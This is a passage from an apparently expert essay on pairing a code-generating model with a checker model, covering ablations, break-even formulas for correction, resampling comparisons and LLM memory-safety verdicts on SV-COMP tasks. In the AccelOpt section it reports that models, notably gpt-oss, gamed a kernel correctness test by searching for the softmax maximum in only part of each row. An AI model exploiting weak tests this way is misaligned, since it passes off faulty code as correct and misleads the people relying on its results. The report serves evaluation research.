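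The counts of solved tasks are less stable than the pass@1 figures, because a task counts as solved after a single success. A method that succeeds on 1% of samples has a 47% chance of solving the task in 64 attempts. On the four shape tasks with reuse, the proposer alone had about one correct sample in 256, which accounts for its one solved task. The extra shape task solved without reuse, which surprised Zhang and colleagues, could easily be luck. It could also be a real repair, since a proposer can reuse a stream in a task where the reference solution does not.

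Reused streams were only one of the proposer's problems. All four tasks that remained unsolved with the guardian needed shape primitives, and three of them needed no reuse. Even on the arithmetic tasks with reuse, more than half of the samples failed. The published results don't separate those failures into missed violations, bad repairs and mistakes that the guardian wasn't prompted to find.

The form of the task description had an effect of comparable size. The proposer alone solved 12 tasks with ordinary Python prompts and 16 with the structured description. Adding the guardian to the latter setup raised the total to 22.

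The paper's best-known figures are larger than these because they include a self-improvement loop. The loop stores correct programs and adds them to later prompts as examples, starting with those from the tasks that were hardest for the models. The complete system solved up to 96% of the tasks. In a March 2025 summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed 3.9 times as many tasks with the complete system as alone. The ablation in the table leaves out the loop, so it measures the guardian's contribution much better.

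### Whether the guardian spoiled sound drafts

On arithmetic tasks without reuse, pass@1 fell from 0.685 without the guardian to 0.663 with it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guardian might corrupt correct programs. That is plausible because the guardian rewrites every program it receives, but a drop this small is weak evidence for it.

There are seven of these tasks with 64 samples each, so each rate rests on 448 samples. The drop amounts to about ten samples, from 307 correct to 297. If we pool the samples and treat them as independent, the standard error of the first rate is

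$$\sqrt{\frac{0.685 \times 0.315}{448}} \approx 0.022.$$

The other rate has nearly the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.031, which is larger than the drop. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 4. On the shape tasks without reuse, pass@1 rose by the same 0.022, or about ten samples, which is why the overall rate did not change. Both changes could be noise, though Zhang and colleagues describe the rise as compensation for the corruption.

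Pooling somewhat overstates the standard error because it ignores differences in task difficulty. The average varies less between runs if some tasks almost always succeed and others almost always fail. But for the drop to reach two standard errors, nearly every task would need a success rate above about 97% or below about 3%. With an average of 0.685, the proposer would have to solve roughly five tasks almost always and two almost never. This is possible, but nothing in the published averages suggests it.

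The calculation also assumes that the two methods used separate drafts. If the guardian received the same drafts that Zhang and colleagues scored for the proposer alone, then a net loss of ten correct samples means that it spoiled at least ten. To find out how many it spoiled, the researchers could run the exact tests on each draft before and after the guardian's rewrite, then count the programs that went from correct to faulty and from faulty to correct. The averages give only the net effect, so they don't show how many programs the guardian spoiled if it also repaired others.

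So the experiment doesn't show whether corruption occurred, but it suggests that any net harm on these tasks was small compared with the gain on tasks with reuse.

### Comparisons that the experiment lacks

The same model played both roles, so the improvement can't come from a stronger second model. It could come from reading the finished draft, from a prompt focused on one rule, from the worked examples of Copy, or from making a second call. The ablation adds all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

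One way to separate them would be to give the proposer its own draft and use its original prompt to have it revise the program. If that worked as well as the guardian, the special role would be unnecessary. Another test would be to add the guardian's three demonstrations to the proposer's prompt and make only one call, since the proposer may have failed to copy streams largely because it had too few examples of when to do so. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

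They also don't match computation. The guardian adds a call to every sample, so the proposer alone could have made more than 64 attempts with the same number of tokens. Extra attempts can raise the number of solved tasks, particularly when one success is enough. They would not raise pass@1, so this objection is weaker for its rise from 0.156 to 0.320. However, the proposer could have used the extra tokens within each attempt to list each stream's uses before writing the final program.

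The exact checker is the most obvious alternative to the guardian. It already identified which programs broke the affine rule, but no version of the system passed its error message to a model. An ordinary program could even have made the repair, by inserting the copies and renaming the inputs without changing any other line. Comparing the guardian with such a program would show how many drafts failed only because of reuse, and how many of those the guardian failed to fix.

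The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but left it out of the ablation to control for the amount of computation. o1 solved 10 of the 26 tasks with eight samples per task, but this result doesn't show whether a guardian would have helped it. All the models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at code, so these effect sizes may no longer hold.

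### What later systems kept

The same lead author's next system, *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), has no guardian. It speeds up existing kernels for Trainium, an Amazon AI chip. A planner suggests a change, an executor writes the new kernel, and a summariser extracts lessons from the fastest and slowest results. In the main configuration, the system writes 144 kernels per task in each of 16 rounds. It runs each kernel on inputs from several random seeds, compares the output with a reference computed on an ordinary processor, and carries the fastest correct kernels into the next round.

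This design mostly selects among kernels instead of repairing them. The system can discard a faulty kernel and use another, and the paper gives protection against coding errors as a reason for making several attempts at each plan. The researchers also adapted the programming guide in the executor's prompt to address the agents' common errors, so warnings that might once have gone to a guardian reach the generator before it writes.

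The change doesn't show that the guardian had failed. AccelOpt starts from working kernels in a different language, whereas the guardian existed to enforce one rule of STeP. In the blog post *AccelOpt*, Zhang (2026) calls the system a follow-up to the 2025 work and gives a different reason for using several agents, saying that each handover gives the next agent a fresh context. The lead author's retrospective on the STeP system, *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Sarukkai and Zhang), credits strict tests and the reuse of stored solutions and does not mention the guardian.

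Relying on selection makes the quality of the tests more important. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that models, especially OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, could exploit the correctness test on some kernels. One case involved softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions:

$$\text{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{x_j - m}}.$$

In exact arithmetic m cancels out, so any value gives the same answer. Kernels set m to the largest number in the row because the exponentials could otherwise become too large for the hardware to represent. The model saved time by searching for the maximum in only the first part of each row. Random inputs with moderate values don't expose this shortcut, but a very large number later in the row could make the kernel fail. The 2025 system tested its output in a similar way, on random inputs of a single size, so some of the programs it counted as correct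 may have had faults the test could not reveal.

Newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar languages. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) reports that frontier models write correct kernels for most simple benchmark tasks on NVIDIA chips, but that their accuracy falls sharply on chips and languages they have rarely seen. Chun's system writes kernels for a FuriosaAI accelerator in a sparsely documented language based on Rust. It records what the compiler allows and rechecks those rules, where it can, when the chip's software changes. Its knowledge of which programs are legal therefore comes from an exact tool, the compiler, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to write theirs into the guardian's prompt by hand.

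A pair much like the proposer and guardian is still used in another field. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), a "Creator" designs models of how materials respond to forces, and an "Inspector" checks that the designs obey physical laws. Without inspection, about one in ten of Claude Opus 4.7's proposals was physically invalid, so the researchers inspect every proposal rather than let the Creator decide when a check is needed. Unlike the guardian, which has to judge by reading alone, the Inspector also has numerical tests that the researchers wrote in advance.

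## How the pair is wired and when it helps

The guardian runs once, taking a draft and returning a complete program. Other systems give the checker more to read, have it comment instead of rewriting, or repeat the check until the checker accepts the result. These choices affect how many faults the checker finds, how much correct work it damages and how much each program costs to produce.

### What the checker sees

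The checker can apply some rules using only the draft. The affine rule is one example, because every use of a stream appears in the program text. Other rules depend on what the user asked for, so the checker also needs to see the request.

Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) give an example from robotics in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*. A user describes a space, its obstacles and a target in ordinary language. A model called the Code Agent turns the description into code for Dionysos, a program that computes how to steer a vehicle to the target without hitting anything. Dionysos can guarantee this only for the boundaries and obstacles it receives. If the Code Agent sets the depth of the space to 8 units when the user said 5, the code runs without an error, but the planned route may leave the space. A second model, the Checker Agent, therefore compares the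 code with the user's description.

A checker can also receive the conversation that led to the draft. Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model leaves it out, so that the review tests whether a new reader can understand the design. Sabry (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured the effect of this choice by planting nine defects in each of 47 design documents and giving each document a scripted drafting conversation. The reviewer model found 94.8% of the decisions missing from the document when it had the conversation, and 62.4% when it had only the document. The conversation made no real difference on defects visible in the document itself (87.5% with it, 88.4% without). If code behaves similarly, the conversation would help a checker notice a forgotten requirement but not an error visible in the code, such as a stream used twice.

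Extra material in the prompt can also do harm. In an experiment from Reitich (2026), *Correction and Corruption*, a model revised 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them in the basic version and 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. The experiment didn't test the generator's own reasoning, but the result is a good reason to measure the effect of that reasoning before adding it to the checker's prompt.

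### What the checker returns and who repairs

Bayat and colleagues' Checker Agent returns either "True" or a list of mismatches, and the Code Agent makes the repair. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) enforces this division more strictly. It builds a team of agents for each kind of task. For completing Python functions, it created separate agents to analyse the specification, choose an algorithm, write the code and verify it. The verifier sees everything the other three produced. It returns PASS or FAIL with a report, and for each problem it proposes a fix and rates the severity. Its instructions forbid it to change the code.

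With this division, a draft that the checker accepts stays unchanged. The generator may also reject a false alarm and leave the code as it is. A checker that returns a whole program, as the guardian does, offers neither protection.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) provides some evidence for treating a checker's output as advice. In its system, an Auditor reads the code and writes tests, and a Fixer repairs the code. The average success rate fell when the Fixer had to pass all of the Auditor's tests, presumably because some were wrong.

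A corrector can also return a patch that changes only certain lines. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for programming contests, compares patches with regenerating the whole program. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, patches raised the share of solved problems from 75.8% to 82.4% on one benchmark and from 41.3% to 49.3% on another. According to the paper, this is because full rewrites often break something the previous draft got right. A patch for a global constraint may still have to change several distant lines together, as the repair of a reused stream does.

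### How many rounds, and what ends them

According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), repair loops usually end when the code passes the available tests or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds. Without tests, the loop has to rely on the checker's verdict.

Meta-Agent allows up to three verification passes for each agent it builds. The verifier sorts failures by type, which determines the step that the system repeats:

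- If the code doesn't do what its specification requires, the system regenerates the code with the verifier's comments.
- If the agent lacks outside information or has the wrong information, the system repeats its web research.
- If the inputs and outputs agreed between agents are at fault, the system plans the team again.

In Xu and Tai's example, the verifier rejected the first version of the specification analyst because its code passed on raw model output instead of extracting the required fields. The system classed this as a failure to follow the specification, so it had to regenerate only the code and could skip repeating the planning, which had taken 198 seconds, and the research, which had taken 474 seconds.

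The finished team handles errors in a similar way. Suppose a function should test whether a distance is less than a threshold, but the code also accepts equality. If the analyst never recorded the strict inequality, the system reruns the analyst. If the analyst recorded it but the code writer ignored it, the system reruns only the code writer. This suits global constraints because the two conflicting parts of a violation may come from different agents.

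Removing verification lowered Meta-Agent's score from 82.7 to 75.6 on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Xu and Tai report only one run and no similar test on code. They also don't compare sorting failures with simply retrying, so the benefit of sorting is unmeasured.

Bayat and colleagues stop the loop after two rounds. In longer loops, the Code Agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid and got past the checker. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because each revision responds to the last error the checker reported, and the loop ends when the checker reports no more errors, even if it has missed one. If the code still fails after two rounds, the system stops and reports what is wrong to the user.

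The test used 60 descriptions of 20 environments. The Code Agent alone produced correct code for 34 descriptions and the pair did so for 39, a difference that could easily be luck. The checker also blocked most of the remaining faulty code. This may be the greater benefit, since returning no route is safer than returning one that goes through a wall. The success rate doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts both outcomes as failures.

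A loop can also end too early. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer and tries again only if it finds the answer wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping rule that doesn't require a verdict on the answer. The model always picks the most probable token when revising, so the same input always gives the same output. Once a revision reproduces its input exactly, further rounds can't change the answer, even if it is wrong, so the system starts a new one.

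### When correction raises the success rate

Suppose drafts fail only by breaking one rule, and the checker runs once on each draft. Five quantities then determine whether it helps:

- v is the share of drafts that violate the rule.
- d is the detection rate, the share of violating drafts that the gate flags.
- r is the repair rate, the share of flagged violations that the corrector fixes.
- f is the false-alarm rate among sound drafts.
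- c is the share of false alarms that end in corruption.

A share v·d·r of all drafts starts faulty and ends sound, while a share (1 − v)·f·c starts sound and ends faulty. The success rate therefore changes by

$$\Delta = v\,d\,r - (1-v)\,f\,c.$$

Take a checker with d = 0.8, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and c = 0.5. It fixes 56% of faulty drafts and spoils 5% of sound ones. If 30% of drafts are faulty, it gains 16.8 percentage points and loses 3.5, so success rises from 70% to 83.3%. If only 3% are faulty, it gains 1.7 points and loses 4.9, so success falls from 97% to 93.8%. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

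$$v^* = \frac{fc}{dr + fc} = \frac{0.05}{0.56 + 0.05} \approx 0.08.$$

The same checker can thus help a weak generator and harm a strong one. Reitich derives an equivalent formula, as does *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026). Reitich points out that the share of faulty drafts a checker must fix to break even rises steeply with the generator's success rate. At 75% success there are three sound drafts for every faulty one, so a checker that spoils 5% of sound drafts must fix 15% of faulty ones. At 95% success there are 19 sound drafts for every faulty one, so the same checker must fix 95% of faulty ones.

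Real drafts also fail for other reasons. If those faults are equally common among drafts that break the rule and drafts that follow it, they shrink the checker's gain and loss by the same factor, so the break-even point does not change.

A detection rate of 0.8 may be too high for subtle faults, since *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models missed many plausible but wrong patches. If the rate were 0.4, the break-even point would rise to about 15%.

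*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One model drafted solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each problem and draft, without running any code, and wrote the final program. The study counts all faults, so the share of faulty drafts the reviewer fixed corresponds to d·r, and the share of sound drafts it spoiled corresponds to f·c.

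| Generator | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Faulty drafts fixed | Sound drafts spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |

Review by GPT-5.5 raised the share of its own drafts that were correct from 71.6% to 84.5%, but lowered Opus 4.7's from 91.4% to 82.8%. Fewer of Opus 4.7's drafts were faulty to begin with, but that explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own faulty drafts and spoiled 7% of its sound ones. At those rates, review helps only when more than about 10% of drafts are faulty. Only 8.6% of Opus 4.7's drafts were faulty, so review would have lost about one correct program on balance. It actually lost ten, because GPT-5.5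 fixed a smaller share of Opus 4.7's faulty drafts than of its own and spoiled a larger share of the sound ones.

A checker's rates therefore depend on which model wrote the drafts. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests one reason. In its tests on models revising their own answers, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often made errors in the setup or logic. Slips are easier to correct on a second reading. If this holds for code, r falls as the generator improves, and a strong generator gains even less than the formula predicts with fixed rates.

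The formula covers a single pass. If the rewritten program goes back to the gate, the gate may catch some of the programs the corrector broke. With the same rates at every pass and no limit on passes, a generator with 3% faulty drafts would end at 97.8% success, slightly above its original 97%. But this calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent from one pass to the next. A checker that wrongly flags a sound program once will probably flag it again, and each extra pass then gives the corrector another chance to break it.

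### An exact checker as the gate

An exact checker flags every violation and no sound draft, so d = 1 and f = 0. If only the drafts it flags go to the corrector, the loss disappears and the change is v·r. The table again uses r = 0.7.

| Share of faulty drafts | Success without a checker | Model as gate and corrector | Exact gate, model as corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 83.3% | 91.0% |
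| 8% | 92% | 91.9% | 97.6% |
| 3% | 97% | 93.8% | 99.1% |

The corrector may still damage a draft, but only one that has already failed the exact check. This is true only if the exact checker runs before the corrector, which it did not do in the guardian's system.

The exact checker covers only its own rule, so the repair rate should count only repairs that also keep the rest of the program correct.

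Reitich's reanalysis of an older experiment with GPT-4 shows the effect of a perfect gate. The model answered 191 of 200 maths problems correctly. After it reviewed all its answers, 183 were correct, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers. When the researchers used the answer key to select only the wrong answers for revision, the model couldn't spoil any correct ones, and the total rose to 195. An answer key isn't available in ordinary use, but a compiler or a counter of stream uses is.

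In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) used tests to decide when a model should repair its code. If a program failed, the model received it back with the error message and could make up to four repairs. All seven models improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on the 164 Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced. The loop never changes a program that passes, so the score can't fall, and the size and timing of the gains are more informative than the fact that every model improved. The first two repairs produced 76–95% of the total improvement.

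### The cost, and what more drafts would achieve

A checker adds at least one model call, and it can't start until the draft is finished. In Xiang and colleagues' study, having GPT-5.5 review its own work raised the average cost per task from $0.19 to $0.31 and the time from 39 to 68 seconds. Elaborate reviews take much longer. In Sabry's experiment, a five-stage review took about nine minutes, while a single reviewer took under two.

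Using a better generator may be cheaper than adding a checker. When Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 89.7% of the final programs were correct, at $0.44 per task. Opus 4.7 working alone reached 91.4% for $0.23.

Even when one model both writes and checks, comparing the pair with a single draft is unfair. Mirzaei explains that three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls, and that seven calls spent on new attempts would also improve the result. Mirzaei compared several methods with repeated sampling, which takes the most common answer, using the same number of generated tokens for each. The tests used maths problems and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. In all ten, a model judged or rewrote its own work.

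Taking the most common answer works for numbers, but correct programs rarely have identical text, so choosing among extra drafts of code requires a test or an exact checker. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared two ways of retrying failed programs on 378 Python tasks. Whenever a program failed its tests, the model either started again from the original prompt or was given its failed program and the test output. Both methods allowed up to eight retries and stopped at the first success.

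With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting again solved 74.9% of the tasks and repair solved 68.8%. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 77.8% and 73.5%. With 7 billion, they were 82.0% and 81.0%, a difference too small to show which method is better. Starting again also used fewer tokens at every size. Verma attributes the difference in results to anchoring, in which models that saw their failed program often returned an almost identical one.

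Arimbur's results with larger models favour repair. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with up to four repairs and 90.9% with five independent samples. Of the other three models, one did better with repair, one tied, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, did better with independent samples. The two methods used different temperatures, so the error messages used in repair may not account for the whole difference.

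Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens, 112,000 against 231,000 for the 70B model, but the comparison is biased towards repair. The repair loop stopped at the first success, while the other method drew all five samples for every problem. If the other method also stopped at its first success, and new samples succeeded about as often as the model's first drafts, it would need at most 276 samples instead of 820. That would take roughly 78,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

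The earlier formula helps explain when each method works better. With an exact gate, a repair succeeds with probability r, and a new draft succeeds with probability 1 − v if drafts are independent. At v = 0.3 and r = 0.7, both methods raise success to 91%. If v is 0.03 and r is still 0.7, a new draft raises success to 99.9% and a repair raises it to 99.1%.

However, failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, which favours repair over a new draft. On the STeP tasks that reused a stream, the proposer alone succeeded only 16% of the time, so a new draft would usually have failed too. Anchoring is also less of a problem there, because the right repair is often the same program with one copy added. None of these equal-budget studies tests a single global constraint, so they don't show whether the guardian was worth its extra call.

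Bilal and colleagues compared revision with repeated sampling at equal computation on maths and reasoning problems. Revision did better by only 1.3 percentage points on average where it corrected more answers than it made wrong, and did worse by 8.7 points where it made more answers wrong than it corrected. Revision can still save time. On one graphics processor, their system took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, while repeated sampling took 176.5 seconds for the same accuracy because it had to produce many answers one after another.

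A checker can also decide when to draw a new draft, without repairing anything. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) uses a trained checker this way. It scores two answers and requests more only if it judges both wrong, and it matched or beat majority voting with up to three times fewer tokens. In the formula, replacing each flagged draft once with a new one makes r equal to 1 − v and c equal to v, so the change becomes

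$$\Delta = v(1-v)(d-f).$$

Replacing flagged drafts with new ones never lowers the success rate as long as the gate flags faulty drafts more often than sound ones. With the example checker, success rises from 70% to 84.7% for the weak generator and from 97% to 99.0% for the strong one. The same gate had harmed the strong generator's results when a model repaired the flagged drafts. The gain shrinks when failures cluster on the same tasks, but even then a false alarm does little harm, because a generator that usually succeeds will usually replace a sound draft with another sound one.

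## How well a model detects violations by reading code

Researchers need programs with known correct verdicts to measure how many faulty drafts a gate catches and how many sound ones it flags by mistake. Memory safety suits this purpose well because large collections of C programs come with trusted answers. It is also a whole-program constraint, since whether a line is safe often depends on what other functions have done to the same block of memory.

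One such collection belongs to SV-COMP, a yearly competition for software verifiers, programs that try either to prove that another program follows a rule or to find a violation. Beyer and Strejček (2026) explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that a C program counts as memory-safe only if it never uses an invalid pointer, never frees memory invalidly and never loses track of memory it has allocated. Two separate rules require a program to free all its memory before it ends and to avoid signed integer overflow.

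### Checking one function at a time

Li and Song tested how well language models apply these three rules by reading code. Their system, NLForge, gives each function f a contract, as Dafny does, made up of a precondition P and a postcondition Q:

$$\{P\}\ f\ \{Q\}$$

Suppose that whenever a function f starts in a state that satisfies condition P and eventually finishes, it ends in a state that satisfies condition Q. A verifier checking a caller of f then needs only P and Q and can ignore f's code. Conventional verifiers usually need a person to write these conditions in a formal language. In NLForge, a language model writes them mostly in plain language, and the same model then judges whether the functions fit together.

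Suppose `read_log` in the following program returns a newly allocated block, or a null pointer if it fails:

```
void close_log(char *p) { free(p); }
void print_log(char *p) { puts(p); }

int main(void) {
    char *p = read_log();
    if (p == NULL) return 1;
    close_log(p);
    print_log(p);
    return 0;
}
```

NLForge would check it in five steps:

1. An ordinary program extracts the functions and builds a call graph, which records which functions call which. Here `main` calls the other three.
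2. The system puts callees before callers, so `main` comes last. If functions call each other in a circle, the system summarises them together and repeats the round when a summary changes, up to a limit.
3. The model summarises what each function allocates, frees and initialises. It records that `read_log` returns a new block that may be null, and that `close_log` frees its argument. For library functions such as `puts`, whose code isn't available, it relies on their documented behaviour.
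4. The model lists what each function requires of its callers. `print_log` requires a pointer that is not null and whose block is still allocated.
5. The model checks each function on the assumption that the function's own requirements hold. NLForge inserts the requirements and effects of each callee as comments around the call, and the prompt asks the model to track the state of memory from line to line.

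In `main`, the block is no longer allocated after the call to `close_log`, so the next call breaks a requirement of `print_log`. The model should report the violation in `main`, not in `print_log`, which is safe as long as its callers meet its requirements. The last step also drops any requirement that a function already meets itself, leaving only those its callers must meet.

The method never needs the whole program in one prompt, but it depends on accurate summaries. If `close_log` freed the block only when a flag was set and the summary omitted that condition, the check of `main` could raise a false alarm. If the summary omitted the release, the check would miss the violation. Li and Song warn that such mistakes can grow as they pass from callee to caller.

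### Verdicts from models and from verifiers

Li and Song ran NLForge with four models on 2,786 tasks from SV-COMP 2026, each with a program and a rule. They compared it with Symbiotic, CPAchecker and UAutomizer, which took the top three places for memory safety in the published results (SV-COMP, 2026). All three are conventional programs. Symbiotic, for example, cuts away code that doesn't affect the rule and runs the rest with symbols in place of concrete inputs.

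The paper uses "positive" in two contradictory ways. It defines the positive class as programs that satisfy the rule, which would make a false positive a missed violation. But it also quotes the competition's scoring weights, which are 1 point for a true positive, 2 for a true negative, −16 for a false positive and −32 for a false negative. Under the rules that Beyer and Strejček set out, a verifier earns 1 point for finding a violation and 2 for a correct proof of safety, and loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. A positive must therefore be a violation, and the paper mostly uses the word that way when discussing its results. The figures below use this meaning.

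| Checker | Missed violations, of 1,266 | False alarms, of 1,520 | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 (0.3%) | 354 (23%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 165 (13%) | 230 (15%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85 (7%) | 330 (22%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 106 (8%) | 424 (28%) | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 |

Sonnet found 1,262 violations and missed only four, but it rejected almost a quarter of the sound programs. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms but missed many more violations. CPAchecker made no errors because it gave no verdict when it could not settle a case, and a tool can avoid both kinds of error this way even when the rule is undecidable.

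A user who needs an answer for every program can still use CPAchecker by rejecting whatever it leaves undecided. Its 247 undecided cases are 92 violations and 155 sound programs, so this approach would miss no violations and raise 155 false alarms. Each of the four models misses more violations and raises more false alarms.

Beyer and Strejček describe a training phase in which the organisers run the submitted tools on the competition's tasks and share the results, so that teams can fix bugs before the final evaluation. This favours the verifiers in the comparison, and CPAchecker's perfect record on these programs doesn't mean it would be perfect on others. Each verifier run could also use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory, which may be too much for a check run after every draft.

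Under the scoring weights, declaring a program safe earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, where p is the probability that it is safe. This is positive only when p exceeds 16/17, or about 94%. The same threshold applies to the probability that a reported violation is real. On these tasks, only Sonnet's "safe" verdicts exceeded it, with 99.7% correct, while 78% of its reported violations were real. For GPT-5.4, 89% of "safe" verdicts and 83% of reported violations were correct.

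So Sonnet's acceptances would have earned points, while its rejections would have lost more than they gained. In a plain sum over all tasks, Sonnet would have scored −2,198 and the other three models even lower, compared with 3,904 for CPAchecker. A tool that never answered would have scored zero. These weights penalize false alarms heavily, and a team that can easily check each report might reasonably prefer milder ones.

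Sonnet missed four violations in total, so it must have caught at least 88 of the 92 that CPAchecker left undecided. Its usefulness as a second opinion on the undecided cases depends on how many of the 155 sound programs among them it rejected, which the published totals don't include.

### Where the false alarms come from

The tasks fall into three categories. Juliet consists of short artificial tests, each built around a known weakness. The data-structure programs work with arrays, linked lists and other structures in memory. The control-flow programs depend mainly on branches and integer variables, and some come from real software such as device drivers and the encryption library OpenSSL.

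| Model | Juliet: missed / false alarms | Data structures: missed / false alarms | Control flow: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 / 98 | 4 / 251 | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 116 / 34 | 36 / 196 | 13 / 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32 / 147 | 44 / 182 | 9 / 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 / 186 | 56 / 234 | 23 / 4 |
| Faulty / sound tasks | 921 / 928 | 259 / 569 | 86 / 23 |

Data structures account for 71% of Sonnet's false alarms and 85% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet rejected 44% of the sound programs in this category, compared with 11% in Juliet. Li and Song explain that these programs require a model to work out, from the text alone, how blocks of memory connect, which function is responsible for freeing them and whether two pointers lead to the same block. For example, a loop that frees a linked list is safe if it saves the link to the next node before freeing the current one, and if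 no node appears in the list twice. The second condition depends on every line that adds a node. A model that can't establish it may report a possible double release.

CPAchecker also had trouble with programs that use data structures, which account for 246 of its 247 undecided cases. The models raised alarms on such programs, whereas CPAchecker gave no answer.

Juliet may make detection look easier than it is. The file names listed in SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* include the type of weakness, such as `CWE190_Integer_Overflow`, and NLForge's prompts contain each function's file path. The path may therefore have indicated which fault to look for, a hint that a checker of ordinary drafts does not get.

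The control-flow figures need more caution, because "positive" may have the opposite meaning there. For data structures, the competition's counts support the reading used here. Its memory-safety tasks on arrays, heap structures and linked lists consist of 245 faulty and 458 sound programs, roughly the same proportions as in the table. But the competition's group that includes control-flow programs has only 15 faulty programs out of 105, while Li and Song's table has 86 positives out of 109. Unless most of those positives are integer overflows, the labels for this category may be reversed. A reversal would hardly change the totals, because the category is so small.

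In these tasks 45% of the programs are faulty, far more than a good generator would produce. If only 10% were faulty, Sonnet, at its overall rates, would reject about 310 of every 1,000 drafts, about 210 of them mistakenly. With the repair and corruption rates from the earlier example (r = 0.7 and c = 0.5), Sonnet would help only if more than 14% of drafts were faulty. For GPT-5.4 the threshold is 11%, even though it misses far more violations. Sonnet becomes the better gate once about 31% of drafts are faulty.

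Agents searching for defects in real software have raised far fewer false alarms. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) examined code that lets Rust programs call libraries written in languages such as C. Its agents found 284 defects in 16 widely used packages, and almost none of their reports were false. But those agents chose what to report, whereas NLForge must give a verdict on every program. It is also unclear how many defects the agents missed, because no one has a complete list of the defects in those packages.

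### Summaries compared with the whole program

To test whether the summaries help, Li and Song also gave three of the models each whole program in a single prompt, with the same question but no summaries. This comparison uses somewhat fewer tasks, so its figures differ from those above. In each table cell, the first number is for the whole program and the second is for summaries.

| Programs | Model | Missed violations | False alarms |
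|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 → 0 | 153 → 96 |
| Juliet | Qwen3.5-27B | 44 → 31 | 63 → 137 |
| Juliet | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 → 25 | 307 → 183 |
| Data structures | Sonnet 4.6 | 13 → 6 | 110 → 206 |
| Data structures | Qwen3.5-27B | 130 → 57 | 42 → 139 |
| Data structures | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26 → 65 | 176 → 177 |
| Control flow | Sonnet 4.6 | 5 → 0 | 4 → 5 |
| Control flow | Qwen3.5-27B | 44 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
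| Control flow | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35 → 23 | 7 → 4 |

Li and Song emphasise that summaries reduced missed violations from 301 to 216 across all models and categories, but false alarms rose from 863 to 948 in the same runs. Qwen's misses fell by 121, while its false alarms rose by 171. Gemini had 48 more misses and 126 fewer false alarms. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a change in how readily each model reports a violation, not a better ability to tell faulty programs from sound ones. Sonnet and Qwen made more errors in total with summaries than without them, and only Gemini made fewer.

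On data structures, the summaries helped Sonnet find seven more violations but added 96 false alarms, possibly because each summary adds requirements that the model must check in the caller. The caller may satisfy a requirement through a property of the data structure that the summary doesn't mention, and the model then reports a violation where none exists.

On control-flow programs, however, the summaries seem to have made the models more accurate. Qwen's misses fell from 44 to 9 without any increase in false alarms. If the labels in this category are reversed, Qwen instead wrongly rejected 9 sound programs, down from 44, which would still be a large improvement. Li and Song attribute the gain to the size and complexity of these programs, which make them harder to follow in a single prompt. Qwen was also the smallest model whose size is public, and it ran in a compressed form on one desktop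 graphics card.

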